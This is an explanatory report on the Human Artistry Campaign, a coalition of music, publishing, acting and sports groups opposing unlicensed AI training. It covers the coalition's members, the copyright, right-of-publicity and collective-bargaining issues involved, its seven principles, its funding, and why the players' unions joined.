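# The Human Artistry Campaign: the coalition behind "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

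## What the coalition is and which rights its members want to protect

On 22 January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of groups from music, publishing, film, photography and professional sport, launched an advertising and signature campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Its organizers accused technology companies of using copyrighted works to build AI systems without asking or paying the owners. More than 700 people signed, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and R.E.M., according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026).

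More than 40 organizations announced the coalition on 16 March 2023, according to *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies. By the time the coalition launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026, it had 180 member organizations around the world, according to Hypebot's *Musicians ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign Launches*. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) says that the US record industry started the coalition and the rest of media and entertainment then backed it.

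The coalition has an unusual mix of members. It includes both record companies and the musicians who bargain with them, as well as the unions of baseball, football and hockey players, even though its name refers to artistry. Who brought the members together, what each wanted and how long they can stay together depend on their interests, which in turn depend on the rights each member has. Different laws apply when a novelist objects that a developer copied her books to build a chatbot and when an actor objects to a film that shows her face but in which she never performed.

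### Why training involves copying

A generative model is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It uses a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), explains training with a much smaller model that only predicts a firm's sales from its advertising budget. The firm starts with a guess, such as sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, compares the predictions with past figures, and changes the two numbers to reduce the errors, ending with something like sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500.

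A language model is trained the same way, except that it predicts the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be a word or part of one). The Office's example is a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. The training software compares those probabilities with the word Jane Austen wrote, "people", and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely after the phrase. It repeats this for every word in all the text the developer has collected. Many image generators instead learn to remove random noise from captioned pictures, until they can produce a new picture from a caption and pure noise.

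The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion told the Office that it had trained the model on two billion pairs of images and captions, and the music company Rightsify estimated that a commercially viable music model needs at least a million songs. It is not settled how much of this data developers need. Researchers from Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, less than 3 percent of the amount used for Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance.

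Most of the copying happens before training begins. Developers download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and cut them into filtered subsets. They then copy the dataset to faster storage, and the software makes temporary copies as it feeds the works to the model in batches. Hardly anyone who wrote to the Office disputed that collecting the works involves copying in the legal sense, and a developer who later deletes the files has still made the copies.

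People dispute whether the finished model also contains copies. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes and its training images around 80,000 gigabytes, so the model cannot contain all of them. But it may contain some. When researchers typed in the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the model returned a portrait nearly identical to one in its training data. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copying the weights infringes only where the model has memorized a substantial part of a work's expression. This matters a good deal to a company that downloads someone else's model, but less to the developer who trained it, because the earlier copies are enough to support a claim against the developer.

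### Copyright, likeness and contract

Copyright protects works in fixed form, such as a novel, a photograph, a song or a recording. The author, or in many cases the author's employer, owns the copyright at first and can sign it away. Nobody else may copy, distribute, adapt, or publicly perform or display the work without the owner's permission. Copyright is federal law and binds everyone, so an owner can enforce it against an AI company she has never dealt with, which is why the January 2026 campaign is mostly about copyright.

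Copyright does not cover a voice or a face, and these gaps affect performers more than publishers. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled on a Ford commercial in which a singer imitated Bette Midler. The court held that a voice is not copyrightable, but it let Midler's claim go ahead under California law because a company may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

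Midler relied on a claim closely related to the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of her name, image, voice or likeness. A federal court coined the term in 1953. The right belongs first to the person herself, though she can license it and in some states her heirs inherit it. She can enforce it against anyone who puts her likeness in an advertisement or on merchandise without consent, and sometimes against a company that knowingly helped. Because the right concerns the use of an identity and not the copying of a file, it is poorly suited to a complaint about AI training itself. It fits much better when someone sells a digital replica, a realistic computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance.

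How much protection she gets depends heavily on where she lives, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024). Judges applying California law found that a robot in a blonde wig and a long gown, turning letters on a game-show set, resembled the television host Vanna White closely enough to support a claim. At the time of the report, Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina recognized no right of publicity. Pennsylvania and Ohio required a showing that the person's identity had commercial value, and Ohio exempted dramatic and musical works. The right lasted 20 years after death in Virginia and 100 in Indiana. Most of these laws cover only commercial use, so they offer little protection against a pornographic fake that nobody is selling. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors, broadcasters and singers,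 wrote in a statement to the Senate that AI regulation starts with protecting members' voices and likenesses.

Union contracts work differently from both. A union negotiates a collective agreement with employers that sets minimum terms for everyone who works under it. The agreement can, for instance, forbid employers to use a replica of an actor without the consent and payment it requires. The union can enforce it only against companies that signed, so it does not bind an AI developer that has never hired an actor. Unlike the statutes, though, the agreement protects the unknown performers it covers as well as it protects stars, even in states with no right of publicity. The U.S. Copyright Office doubted that such agreements would spread to many other industries, particularly where workers do not bargain collectively.

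### Fair use

A copyright owner who proves that an AI developer copied her work may still lose, because US law allows some copying without permission under the doctrine of fair use. Fair use is the main defense of AI companies, and they have the burden of proving it. Courts must weigh four factors together, with no set formula.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it has a further purpose or different character from the original and whether it is commercial. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that this factor weighed against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had changed the photograph he worked from, but the magazine used his portrait for substantially the same purpose as the photograph. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that training has a different purpose from reading or listening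 because it identifies patterns of language across a large body of text and does not aim to reproduce anyone's expression. The record companies' associations answered that copying works to build a system whose output competes with them is about as far from fair use as possible.

The second factor is the nature of the work, and creative works generally get more protection here than factual ones. The third is how much of the work the copier took. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work, which can include lost sales and lost license fees. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reports that the coalition cites the licensing agreements several AI companies have already signed as proof that a market exists. If some developers pay for training material, an owner whose work another developer took without paying can argue under the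 fourth factor that she lost a fee.

Developers and their investors consider a licensing market unrealistic at the scale they need. The venture capital firm a16z argued that nobody can identify the owners of billions of pieces of text from millions of websites, and that copyright liability would kill or badly hamper AI development in the United States. The Copyright Office believes courts should consider each use during development and deployment separately, along with the finished system's purpose.

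### Licenses and opt-outs

A license is permission for a stated use, usually in return for payment. If a license is required, developers may not use a work until its owner grants one, whereas an opt-out system lets them use it unless the owner has objected. The European Union has adopted a version of the opt-out for text and data mining.

Copyright owners who wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the opt-out, partly for practical reasons. Only the developer knows what it is copying, so an owner may not find out in time to object. If a work circulates online, it is unclear whether its owner would have to mark every copy. An objection also does little about models already trained on the work, since, according to the Copyright Alliance, nobody had a reliable way to remove whole works from a trained model at scale.

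The coalition's founding principles call for free-market licensing, with owners in control of how others use their works. In its launch text, as printed in Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), the coalition also says creators must "retain the right to opt out of GenAI training altogether". The phrase "opt out" is a little confusing beside those principles. Since the sentence follows a passage praising licensing, it most likely means that owners should be free to refuse every offer, which is a stronger demand than the European rule.

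Some licensing systems do take that freedom away. Under a compulsory license, anyone may use the work on terms the government sets, and the owner cannot refuse. The RIAA told the Office that this would mean royalties below the market rate, and the National Music Publishers' Association called it "an extreme remedy". Extended collective licensing is a halfway arrangement in which one body negotiates for every owner in a class of works, including those who never joined it, unless they withdraw. The Authors Guild proposed such a scheme to collect money for works that developers had already used, and the Graphic Artists Guild thought it could suit visual artists. The RIAA opposed it for sound recordings, where it saw a voluntary market already operating. All of these groups belonged to the coalition from the start.

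### Companies, workers and professionals

These differences arise partly because the coalition's members are different kinds of organization. The RIAA is a trade association of companies. The American Federation of Musicians is a union that bargains with the people who hire its members. Professional Photographers of America is a professional society of individual photographers, many of them self-employed, and it does not bargain with employers. A freelance photographer typically owns the copyright in her pictures but has no collective agreement, while a session musician may be covered by a collective agreement but own no copyright.

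A group's name does not always show whether it is a union. The Authors Guild is a professional society, but the Writers Guild of America is a union that bargains with film and television studios. The players' associations of the sports leagues are also unions. No Film School's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* lists the Writers Guild among the groups involved in the January 2026 campaign.

A single recording can involve several of these organizations. Suppose a singer makes an album for a major label. Her contract typically assigns the copyright in the recording to the label, and a songwriter or music publisher owns a separate copyright in each song. She keeps the right of publicity in her voice, though the label usually has permission to use her name and likeness to promote the album. Since April 2024, her union, SAG-AFTRA, has had an agreement with several major labels covering consent and payment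 for replicas of singers' voices.

If a developer copies the album to train a music generator, the label holds the claim over the recording, and the singer may have none. If a stranger advertises a car with an imitation of her voice, using a new tune and no sound from the album, the singer may sue if her state protects voices. The label has no copyright claim in that case, because copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from imitating its sound. If the label wants to release a track with a synthetic version of her, she can turn to the union agreement.

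The label can also license the album to the developer, and then her contract determines whether she has any say in the deal or share of the money. Complete Music Update reports that groups of music creators in several countries have begun to complain that the major record companies disclose too little about such deals with the AI music services Udio and Suno.

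## How the coalition was formed in March 2023

Record companies' trade associations and the unions that bargain with those companies announced the coalition together on 16 March 2023 at South by Southwest, an annual festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas. They held a panel there called "Welcome to the Machine: Art in the Age of A.I.", according to the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. Rob Levine, an editor at Billboard, moderated it. The speakers were songwriter and voice actor Dan Navarro, singer-songwriter Jessy Wilson, and Erin Reilly, a University of Texas professor who specializes in immersive technology.

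The organizers also put out a press release with seven principles for the use of AI, a list of members and an appeal to sign a petition supporting the principles. The copy on the RIAA's website has a headline about "40+ groups representing artists, performers, writers, athletes & more". However, the panel had no athlete or photographer, and most of the worries behind the launch came from music.

### What had alarmed the music business

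ChatGPT had been available for less than four months, and more specialized tools were already reaching musicians. Rolling Stone India's launch report, *A Bunch of Top Music Advocates Want to Ensure AI Doesn’t Replace*, mentions Soundful and Boomy, which gave users melodies and beats within seconds. It also mentions fake speeches in President Biden's voice spreading on TikTok. The magazine acknowledged that no tool had yet produced a finished pop song worthy of a Grammy.

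Imitation of singers had gone further. Tencent Music in China had released more than 1,000 songs with AI vocals that mimicked human voices, and one of them had passed 100 million streams by November 2022, according to Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA and over 30 other groups launch AI campaign*. Tencent was also promoting software that could create new vocals in the voices of dead artists. The DJ David Guetta had used AI tools to write and record an imitation Eminem track without Eminem's involvement, according to Complete Music Update's *Music industry organisations back Human Artistry Campaign* (2023).

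Record companies had a separate complaint about AI training. Michael Nash, the chief digital officer of Universal Music Group, wrote shortly before the launch that most AI systems were trained on copyrighted works whose owners had neither agreed nor been paid. He also feared that a flood of imitations would make original music harder to find.

Governments had not settled whether AI developers needed permission to use copyrighted work. Britain's Intellectual Property Office had proposed a copyright exception for data mining by AI developers, but it was on hold by March 2023. In the United States, some people argued that fair use covered at least some data mining. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in both countries. On the day the campaign launched, the U.S. Copyright Office announced a review of AI and copyright, and said it would not register material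 that a machine had produced from only a person's prompt.

The organizers also remembered what file sharing had done to them. Napster, which let people swap recordings for free, appeared in 1999, and the record industry's response made the industry so unpopular that 25 years later the Los Angeles Times titled an article *The RIAA, villain of the Napster era, turns its sights on AI* (2024). Richard Burgess, head of the American Association of Independent Music, said at the launch that his members would not sit by "while Big Tech once again defines the rules". A summer 2023 column in TheWrap, *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI*, credits creators with avoiding "the Napster mistake" by organizing within months of ChatGPT's release.

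### The founding members

The founding release lists 45 members. Sorted by field, they fall out like this:

| Field | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 31 | RIAA, National Music Publishers' Association, Recording Academy, SoundExchange, American Federation of Musicians and 26 others |
| Visual art | 4 | American Photographic Artists, Concept Art Association, Graphic Artists Guild, Professional Photographers of America |
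| Publishing and news | 3 | Association of American Publishers, Authors Guild, News Media Alliance |
| Sport | 3 | MLB Players Association (baseball), NFL Players Association (football), NHL Players' Association (hockey) |
| Acting | 2 | SAG-AFTRA, International Federation of Actors |
| Labor federations | 2 | AFL-CIO and its Department for Professional Employees |

Music groups therefore made up more than two-thirds of the list. A few members could fit in another category, since SAG-AFTRA also represents singers and the American Federation of Musicians is a labor union, but music groups would still be the majority under any reasonable sorting.

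The 31 music groups had quite different interests. The RIAA represents more than 1,600 recorded music companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’ sees membership*. IFPI does similar work internationally, and the BPI does it in Britain. ASCAP, SESAC and Global Music Rights collect royalties for songwriters and publishers. Other members represented gospel, folk, Americana and church music, managers, or Black artists and executives. The list also has blogs, including The Trichordist and Music Tech Policy. The figure "40+ groups" is accurate, but it counts a blog and the AFL-CIO, a federation whose unions have millions of members, as one group each.

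The baseball, hockey and football players' associations all joined at the launch, for reasons that have more to do with likeness than with copyright. The football players' association may have been a late addition, since Music Business Worldwide printed a list of 35 names that day that included the other two associations but not football's. SoundExchange (2023), which collects royalties when digital services play recordings, released a list of 42 names the same day that included all three. One copy of the RIAA release has 45 names, and another adds the royalty collector BMI. The Authors Guild appears in both copies of the RIAA release but in neither of the shorter lists. The organizers were probably still adding members as the release went out.

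The Writers Guild of America and the Directors Guild of America were not on the initial list, so the performers' union was the only Hollywood union on it. The News Media Alliance, a trade association of news publishers, joined, but the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, did not. Two photographers' groups joined without the American Society of Media Photographers (ASMP). The Writers Guild still had not joined that summer, when its members were on strike partly over AI, and appeared among the coalition's allies only later.

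The major film studios and streaming services also refused to sign the seven principles, according to TheWrap. Its columnist suspected that they objected to a sentence in one of the principles about making sure human creators are paid. The same principle would deny copyright to anything a machine had made alone, which gave studios that planned to make footage with AI another reason to hesitate.

### The seven principles

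In Principle 1, the coalition accepts AI as the latest in a series of tools that artists have used to express themselves. Its examples, which include piano rolls, guitar pedals and drum machines, all come from music. The coalition also approves of AI that recommends songs, handles scheduling or speeds up payments. In Principle 2, it states its belief that only humans can create works with the kind of meaning that comes from lived experience. Complete Music Update responded "Yeah, maybe" to that claim.

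Principle 3 contains most of what the members wanted. It covers copyrighted works and performers' voices and likenesses, and the coalition states in the heading that using either "requires authorization, licensing, and compliance" with state and federal law. For copyrighted works, this was a position on an open legal question, because no US court had yet decided whether fair use covers training a generative model.

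The coalition demanded that developers license the copyrighted works they train on, in a free market, and that "creators and copyright owners" keep exclusive control over how others use their content. It also demanded that a company adopting a model trained by someone else make sure the earlier developer had licenses. This last demand went further than existing law as the U.S. Copyright Office later interpreted it, because the Office applied that law to copied weights only in cases of memorization.

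The phrase "creators and copyright owners" also leaves a conflict unresolved. When a singer has signed her recordings over to a label, she and the label cannot both have exclusive control. The principle has no rule for cases where the label wants to license an album for training and the singer does not, or for how the two should divide the money. These omissions were perhaps unavoidable in a text that both the RIAA and SAG-AFTRA could sign.

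The last sentence, on likeness, allows the use of "performers' and athletes' voices and likenesses" only with their consent and "fair market compensation for specific uses". If consent has to be for specific uses, an employer's contract that signs away every future digital version of an actor or a ballplayer doesn't meet the principle, even if she agreed to it. The demand therefore applies to labels, studios and teams as well as to AI companies.

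This is the only place in the seven principles where athletes appear. SoundExchange reproduced only the headings in its release, and those mention "professional performers" but not athletes. Neither version mentions people outside those two groups. The coalition later widened its position in *@Human_Artistry Campaign Endorses NO FAKES Act to Protect Personhood from AI* (2025), backing a federal right in voice and image for everyone.

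Putting copyright and likeness into one principle made the coalition possible, because baseball players and book publishers could both support it. But the two rights can favor different members of the coalition, which includes both artists and the companies they work with. A few weeks after the launch, Music Business Worldwide quoted the Israeli music executive Ran Geffen Levy, who imagined software that composes in the style of a famous musician and carries her name. The seller would typically need a license from her or her estate, not from her label or publisher, and she could ask for a share of the income. Levy thought AI might strengthen artists' position against these companies.

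In its fourth principle, the coalition opposes new exemptions from copyright or other intellectual property laws that would let AI developers "exploit creators without permission or compensation". It calls such exemptions "special shortcuts or legal loopholes" and argues that they would hurt creators' incomes and weaken the incentive to invest in new work. The British data-mining proposal was the obvious example in March 2023. Because the principle extends beyond copyright, it also covers exemptions from likeness laws, which would matter to the athletes.

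The word "new" limits principle 4 to changes in the law. A court that accepted fair use as a defense of AI training would be applying an existing exception. The coalition could counter that risk only with principle 3 and its members' lawsuits. Principle 4 also does not clearly rule out a compulsory license, because creators would at least be paid, but principle 3 does rule one out by demanding free-market licensing.

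Principle 5 would limit copyright to human work. This was already the rule in the United States, as the U.S. Copyright Office confirmed the same day. British law, however, gave some protection to "computer-generated works", and officials had recently decided to keep that protection. The rule helps people who sell human work, because a company that generates thousands of songs cannot claim copyright in them.

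In principle 6, on transparency, the coalition calls for developers to keep complete records of the works, performances and likenesses they use, and to label purely AI-generated content with a description of "all inputs and methodology". The records would help owners find out whether a developer had copied their work. The labeling demand is hard to take literally, because no label could describe every image used to train a system like Stable Diffusion. In principle 7, the coalition asks policymakers to give creators "a seat at the table" when they write laws on AI.

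### Who started the coalition, who runs it and who pays

The founding release does not name a founder. In January 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *Cyndi Lauper, Bonnie Raitt and other artists join AI licensing campaign* described the coalition as "formed in 2023" by the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), without giving a source. At the launch, the Recording Academy had described a joint effort with SAG-AFTRA, the RIAA, SoundExchange and the NMPA, while SoundExchange called itself a founding member. These accounts can all be true if the RIAA and NMPA had the idea and recruited the others before March 2023.

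The evidence for the RIAA's role is much stronger, since it owns the coalition's name. GleanMark's *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*, a listing of trademark records, shows that the RIAA applied to register "Human Artistry Campaign" as a service mark, a trademark for services, on 25 January 2024 and obtained the registration on 31 December. Under US law, the owner of a mark is expected to use it or control how others use it, so the RIAA would probably keep the name if the other members left. In 2002, the RIAA had also applied to register "Music United for Strong Internet Copyright", the name of an earlier copyright campaign.

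RIAA staff also work for the coalition. A staff announcement, reposted as *The Recording Industry Association Of America (RIAA) Elevates Two Executives*, lists support for the coalition among the duties of Erin Burr, who leads the RIAA's media outreach. When Tennessee's governor signed a law on voice and likeness at a Nashville bar in March 2024, a photographer working for the coalition photographed the RIAA's chief executive, Mitch Glazier, speaking at the event. The Los Angeles Times printed the picture with the coalition named in the credit. These details suggest that the RIAA does much of the coalition's daily work, but they don't prove the charge by some critics that it dictates the coalition's positions.

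Moiya McTier, the coalition's best-known representative, comes from outside the record industry. Her speaker profile from the technology trade show CES, *Moiya McTier*, describes her as an astrophysicist and folklorist who used machine learning in her research. The coalition hired her in the summer of 2023 as its "explainer-in-chief". TheWrap explained that she was not a chief executive or executive director because the coalition "isn't that kind of organization" and works by consensus. By April 2025 her title was senior advisor. In 2026, *AI Regulation Isn’t Dead in D.C. But It’s Close*, from the speakers' agency WWSG, called her the coalition's "lead spokesperson and lobbyist". Neither TheWrap nor WWSG says who pays her.

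On present evidence, the coalition looks like an informal alliance that depends on its members for staff and money, rather than a legal entity. A nonprofit corporation would normally own its name and file a yearly tax return, but the RIAA owns the coalition's name, and brief searches of public records found no tax return under it. They also found no lobbying registration under that name, despite the agency's description of McTier. A more thorough search, or one under another legal name, might find something.

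Joining the coalition seems to have required little more than agreeing with its principles. The founding release invites groups to join through the website and contains nothing about fees, a board or voting. American Photographic Artists announced only "an association with" the coalition, in a notice that repeats much of the release word for word.

How much each member contributes is not public. The NMPA's tax filings give a partial view, since US nonprofits must list their larger grants to other organizations. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by National Music Publishers Association Inc* (2026) lists 43 grants worth about $1.48 million in tax years 2020 to 2025. None went to the coalition, and nothing links any of the money to its work. The RIAA received $45,000: $10,000 in each of 2023 and 2024 to sponsor events, and $25,000 in 2025 for "general support". Songwriters of North America, another founding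 member, received $110,000.

The RIAA is the most likely main funder, but no public document confirms it. The filings would not show a bill that the NMPA paid directly to an advertising agency, and the latest one covers the year to June 2025, before the January 2026 campaign. The RIAA could also include the coalition's costs in its ordinary communications spending, where an outsider could not identify them.

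### Older alliances

Forty-five groups could agree on a text so soon after ChatGPT appeared partly because many of them had worked together before. In January 2020, for example, the RIAA and the NMPA sent the US Patent and Trademark Office joint comments on AI, *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020). Record companies and music publishers often disagree over how to divide royalties, but they had the same reason to want AI developers to pay for recordings and songs.

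SoundExchange began even closer to the RIAA. GleanMark lists its name as a former RIAA trademark, applied for in December 2000, three years before SoundExchange became independent. The Recording Academy had co-founded the musicFIRST Coalition, which campaigns for music creators' rights. According to the Recording Academy, one of the coalition's complaints is that American radio stations pay performers nothing for playing their recordings. Performers and record companies had long been on the same side against radio stations on this issue, much as they now were against AI developers.

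SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the football players' association all belonged to the AFL-CIO, and the baseball players' association had joined it in September 2022, six months before the coalition's launch. The AFL-CIO then joined the coalition too, as did its Department for Professional Employees, an alliance of unions for professional and technical workers. These ties help explain why athletes' unions joined a group that music organizations had started, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because The NewsGuild also belongs to an AFL-CIO union and was not on the list.

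SAG-AFTRA connected the two networks. It bargains with record labels and studios, and it had spent years on the issue that mattered most to athletes, the misuse of their likenesses. Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, said in the founding release that the union had "long fought for protections against misappropriation of our members' voices, likenesses and performances". He did not mention copyright in his statement, whereas David Israelite of the NMPA asked in the same release for "strong copyright law and policy".

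### From 40 members to 180

The coalition grew fastest in its first months. Within a few weeks, its membership rose by about half to more than 70. Music Business Worldwide reported that the new members included music industry groups from Argentina, Austria, Canada and Germany. By summer 2023 the coalition had 150 members in 33 countries, according to TheWrap. In April 2025 the Human Artistry Campaign counted more than 180 in 34 countries.

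These totals count organizations, many of which represent some of the same companies or people. Universal belongs to the RIAA in the United States and the BPI in Britain, and IFPI represents the same industry worldwide. An actor can be represented in the coalition through SAG-AFTRA, the International Federation of Actors and the AFL-CIO at once. Each additional country's record industry association raised the total by one but did not necessarily represent a new kind of interest.

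By the summer, BandLab, a music-making app with AI features, had become the first member from the AI technology business. Music Business Worldwide's report on the coalition's early growth had named it as one of the products that worried music creators. McTier praised BandLab's leadership and said she hoped other companies would follow. Technology companies never became a large part of the membership, and total membership hardly changed after the spring of 2025. In 2026, WWSG still listed it as more than 180.

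## Why athletes' unions were founding members

The players' associations of baseball, football and hockey probably joined the coalition to protect their licensing income. They license their members' names and faces to companies that make trading cards, jerseys and video games, and AI makes it much easier to use a player's face without paying. This is an inference, because none of the three seems to have explained publicly why it joined. The inference is fairly safe for baseball, whose union's licensing company described its worries about AI to the US government in August 2024, but the evidence for football and hockey is weaker.

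### How group licensing works

Group licensing lets a company put every player in the National Football League (NFL) on a trading card by signing one contract instead of negotiating with more than 2,000 people. Players assign part of their rights to the union, the union's licensing company sells those rights as a package, and the players and the union share the money.

According to the website of the NFLPA, the football players' union, a player assigns his rights either by signing a Group Licensing Assignment form or through paragraph 4(b) of his NFL contract, a standard document whose terms the league and the union negotiate. Either way, the union gets the exclusive right to use his name, number, likeness, voice, signature, photograph and biographical details in licensing programs that involve six or more players. The Knight Commission, which studies college sports, points out that he can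 still make individual deals.

The NFLPA counts players toward the six-player threshold even if they appear one at a time in a series, so a set of six cards with one face on each needs a union license. For the 2025 season, Hasbro made a version of the guessing game Guess Who? with 48 players from all 32 teams, according to the NFLPA (2026). Without a group license, Hasbro would have needed 48 separate deals.

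In baseball the threshold is three players. *MLB Players, Inc*, a web page of the Major League Baseball Players Association, gives the examples of one poster showing three players and three posters showing one player each, sold in the same year. The threshold also applies to advertising, so a shoe company can hire two ballplayers directly but has to go to the union for a third.

Each union does its selling through a for-profit company it owns, NFL Players Inc. for football and MLB Players, Inc. for baseball. The baseball company has nearly 100 customers, and it also approves products and sometimes sues to protect the players' rights. Both unions do some of their licensing through OneTeam Partners, a firm that serves several players' associations.

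The league owns the team names, logos and colors, while the union has the rights to players' names, likenesses, numbers and signatures, according to The Licensing Letter, a trade publication. A union license therefore does not cover uniforms, so card makers usually buy a license from each. The quarterback Shedeur Sanders has a personal contract with the card maker Panini, which lost its NFL card license in April 2026. Front Office Sports' *Shedeur Sanders’s $17.7M in Licensing Income Was Mostly From Trading Cards* (2026) reports that he cannot wear his Cleveland Browns uniform on Panini's cards if he stays with the company.

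### Where the money goes

Football players receive premium royalties every quarter and an equal share of royalties once a year, according to NFLPA's *The Group Licensing Assignment (GLA)*. Even a reserve lineman whose merchandise doesn't sell gets the equal share, as long as he has assigned his rights. The premium royalties seem to depend on how well a player's own merchandise sells. Shedeur Sanders earned a record $17.7 million through the union in the 2025 season, when his salary was about $1 million, according to Front Office Sports' *Shedeur Sanders Banked Record $17.7M in NFLPA Group Licensing Income* (2026). That total includes his personal Panini contract, so it overstates what group licensing alone can earn.

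Some of the money stays with the union. The NFLPA's licensing company says in *We Connect Businesses with the Collective Power of NFL Players* that it sells the players' likenesses partly "to fund the union". The football union received $297 million from its four main licensing customers in the year to 28 February 2026, up from $202.6 million the year before, according to its annual report to the Labor Department. Trading cards brought in $93.1 million, compared with an average of nearly $29 million a year from 2016 to 2025.

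The baseball union gets most of its income from licensing. In 2023 it earned $152.1 million of its $173.3 million in revenue that way, according to Front Office Sports. In 2025 the merchandise company Fanatics paid it $106.4 million and OneTeam paid it $40.2 million, Newsday reported.

Licensing money also helps the baseball players hold out in labor disputes. Since 2024 they have let the union keep their licensing checks so that it could pay them if the owners locked them out after their labor agreement expired on 1 December 2026, according to ESPN's *MLBPA increases war chest to $415M ahead of possible lockout*. The union had $415 million in cash, Treasury securities and other investments at the end of 2025. Saving licensing money for this purpose is an old practice, according to Front Office Sports' *MLBPA Builds $519M War Chest As CBA Showdown Looms* (2026). A company that uses players'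 faces without a license deprives them of royalties and so slightly weakens their position against the owners. The union does not seem to have made this argument about AI.

### From baseball cards to video games

Athletes played a large part in creating the right that these unions sell. Judge Frank (1953), in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.*, named the right of publicity in a dispute over pictures of ballplayers. Haelan, which sold chewing gum, had contracts giving it the exclusive right to use certain players' photographs with its gum. Topps, a rival, knew about the contracts and persuaded players to let it use their pictures as well. Haelan sued Topps, and the players brought no claims of their own.

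Topps argued that Haelan had no right to enforce against it. New York law let a person object to the commercial use of his picture as an invasion of privacy, but he could not transfer that right to a company. On this view, a player who signed with Haelan had only promised not to sue Haelan. A majority of the federal appeals court disagreed and held that a person has a separate right in the publicity value of his photograph, which he can grant exclusively to one company.

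Frank wrote that ballplayers and actors, "far from having their feelings bruised" by publicity, would feel deprived if advertisers stopped paying them for it. He reasoned that they would usually earn nothing unless they could sell an advertiser exclusive rights. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to determine which of Haelan's contracts Topps had interfered with, and when.

Group licensing relies on the same idea, since a union can sell only rights that players can transfer. Frank's point about exclusivity also helps explain the unions' interest in AI. Fanatics agreed to a 20-year card deal with the football union, according to Front Office Sports' *Fanatics Strikes 20-Year Trading Card Deal with NFLPA*. Such a deal is worth less if anyone can generate and sell convincing cards of the same players. Topps eventually became one of the unions' biggest customers, paying the baseball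 union $49.6 million in 2023.

Two former college quarterbacks later tested the right against video games. Electronic Arts (EA) published a series called NCAA Football, named after the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs college sports. EA licensed the schools' names, uniforms and stadium songs but not the players' likenesses, which the association's rules at the time prohibited the players from selling.

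The Third Circuit's *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc.* (2013) concerned Ryan Hart, who had played for Rutgers University. The game's Rutgers quarterback wore Hart's number, 13, and had his height, weight, hair color, visor and wristband. For the appeal, EA admitted that it had violated Hart's right of publicity, but it argued that the First Amendment protected the game as free speech. The trial judge had agreed with EA.

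The appeals court applied a California test that protects a work as free speech if it adds enough creative material to transform a person's identity. A drawing that turns two musicians into half-worm villains passes this test. EA's game failed because it showed Hart playing college football, and so "the digital Ryan Hart does what the actual Ryan Hart did while at Rutgers". The judges voted two to one to reverse the ruling for EA and send the case back.

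A second appeals court reached the same conclusion about Samuel Keller, who had played for Arizona State and Nebraska. EA had sent questionnaires to the teams' equipment managers to help it copy players' distinctive playing habits. Judges Bybee and Thomas (2013) disagreed in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* about how much one player mattered in a game with thousands. Bybee wrote for the majority that EA could not "hide behind the numerosity of its potential offenses", since it had gone to great trouble to imitate each player. Thomas dissented because he thought the game's creative elements outweighed its use of relatively unknown athletes.

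The court refused EA's request to throw out Keller's claim. Both rulings stopped EA from winning early on free-speech grounds, but neither made it pay damages or finally decided that it was liable. Bybee's point about numbers is especially useful to a union that sells likenesses in bulk, where no single player contributes much to the product.

The players' associations of baseball, football, hockey, basketball and soccer submitted joint arguments to both courts in support of the quarterbacks. So did the Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, which later merged to form SAG-AFTRA. One of their lawyers in both cases was Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who would speak for SAG-AFTRA at the coalition's launch. The coalition's three founding athletes' unions had therefore been on the same side as the performers' unions a decade earlier.

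The Association of American Publishers, another founding member, was probably on the opposite side. In Keller's case, it joined a group of media and video game companies whose lawyers had represented a similar group supporting EA against Hart. Publishers had reason to be cautious about a broad right of publicity, since they sell books about real people.

### What the baseball union's company told the government

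On 5 August 2024, Shawn McDonald, head of business and legal affairs at MLB Players, Inc., spoke at a public meeting of the US Patent and Trademark Office. The transcript, USPTO's *Name, Image, and Likeness Protection in the Age of AI* (2024), is the clearest public account of what a founding athletes' union wanted from AI policy. The union had joined the coalition 17 months earlier, in March 2023, so the transcript is only indirect evidence of its concerns at that time.

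McDonald said that unauthorized use makes a player's name less valuable and deprives him of payment. It can also connect him with a company or opinion he doesn't support. McDonald thought this was a particular problem for athletes in a polarized period, when many products have political associations and fans notice what players endorse. He said AI makes these same harms much more likely because the images are so easy to create. He did not object to AI content that players had approved and been paid for.

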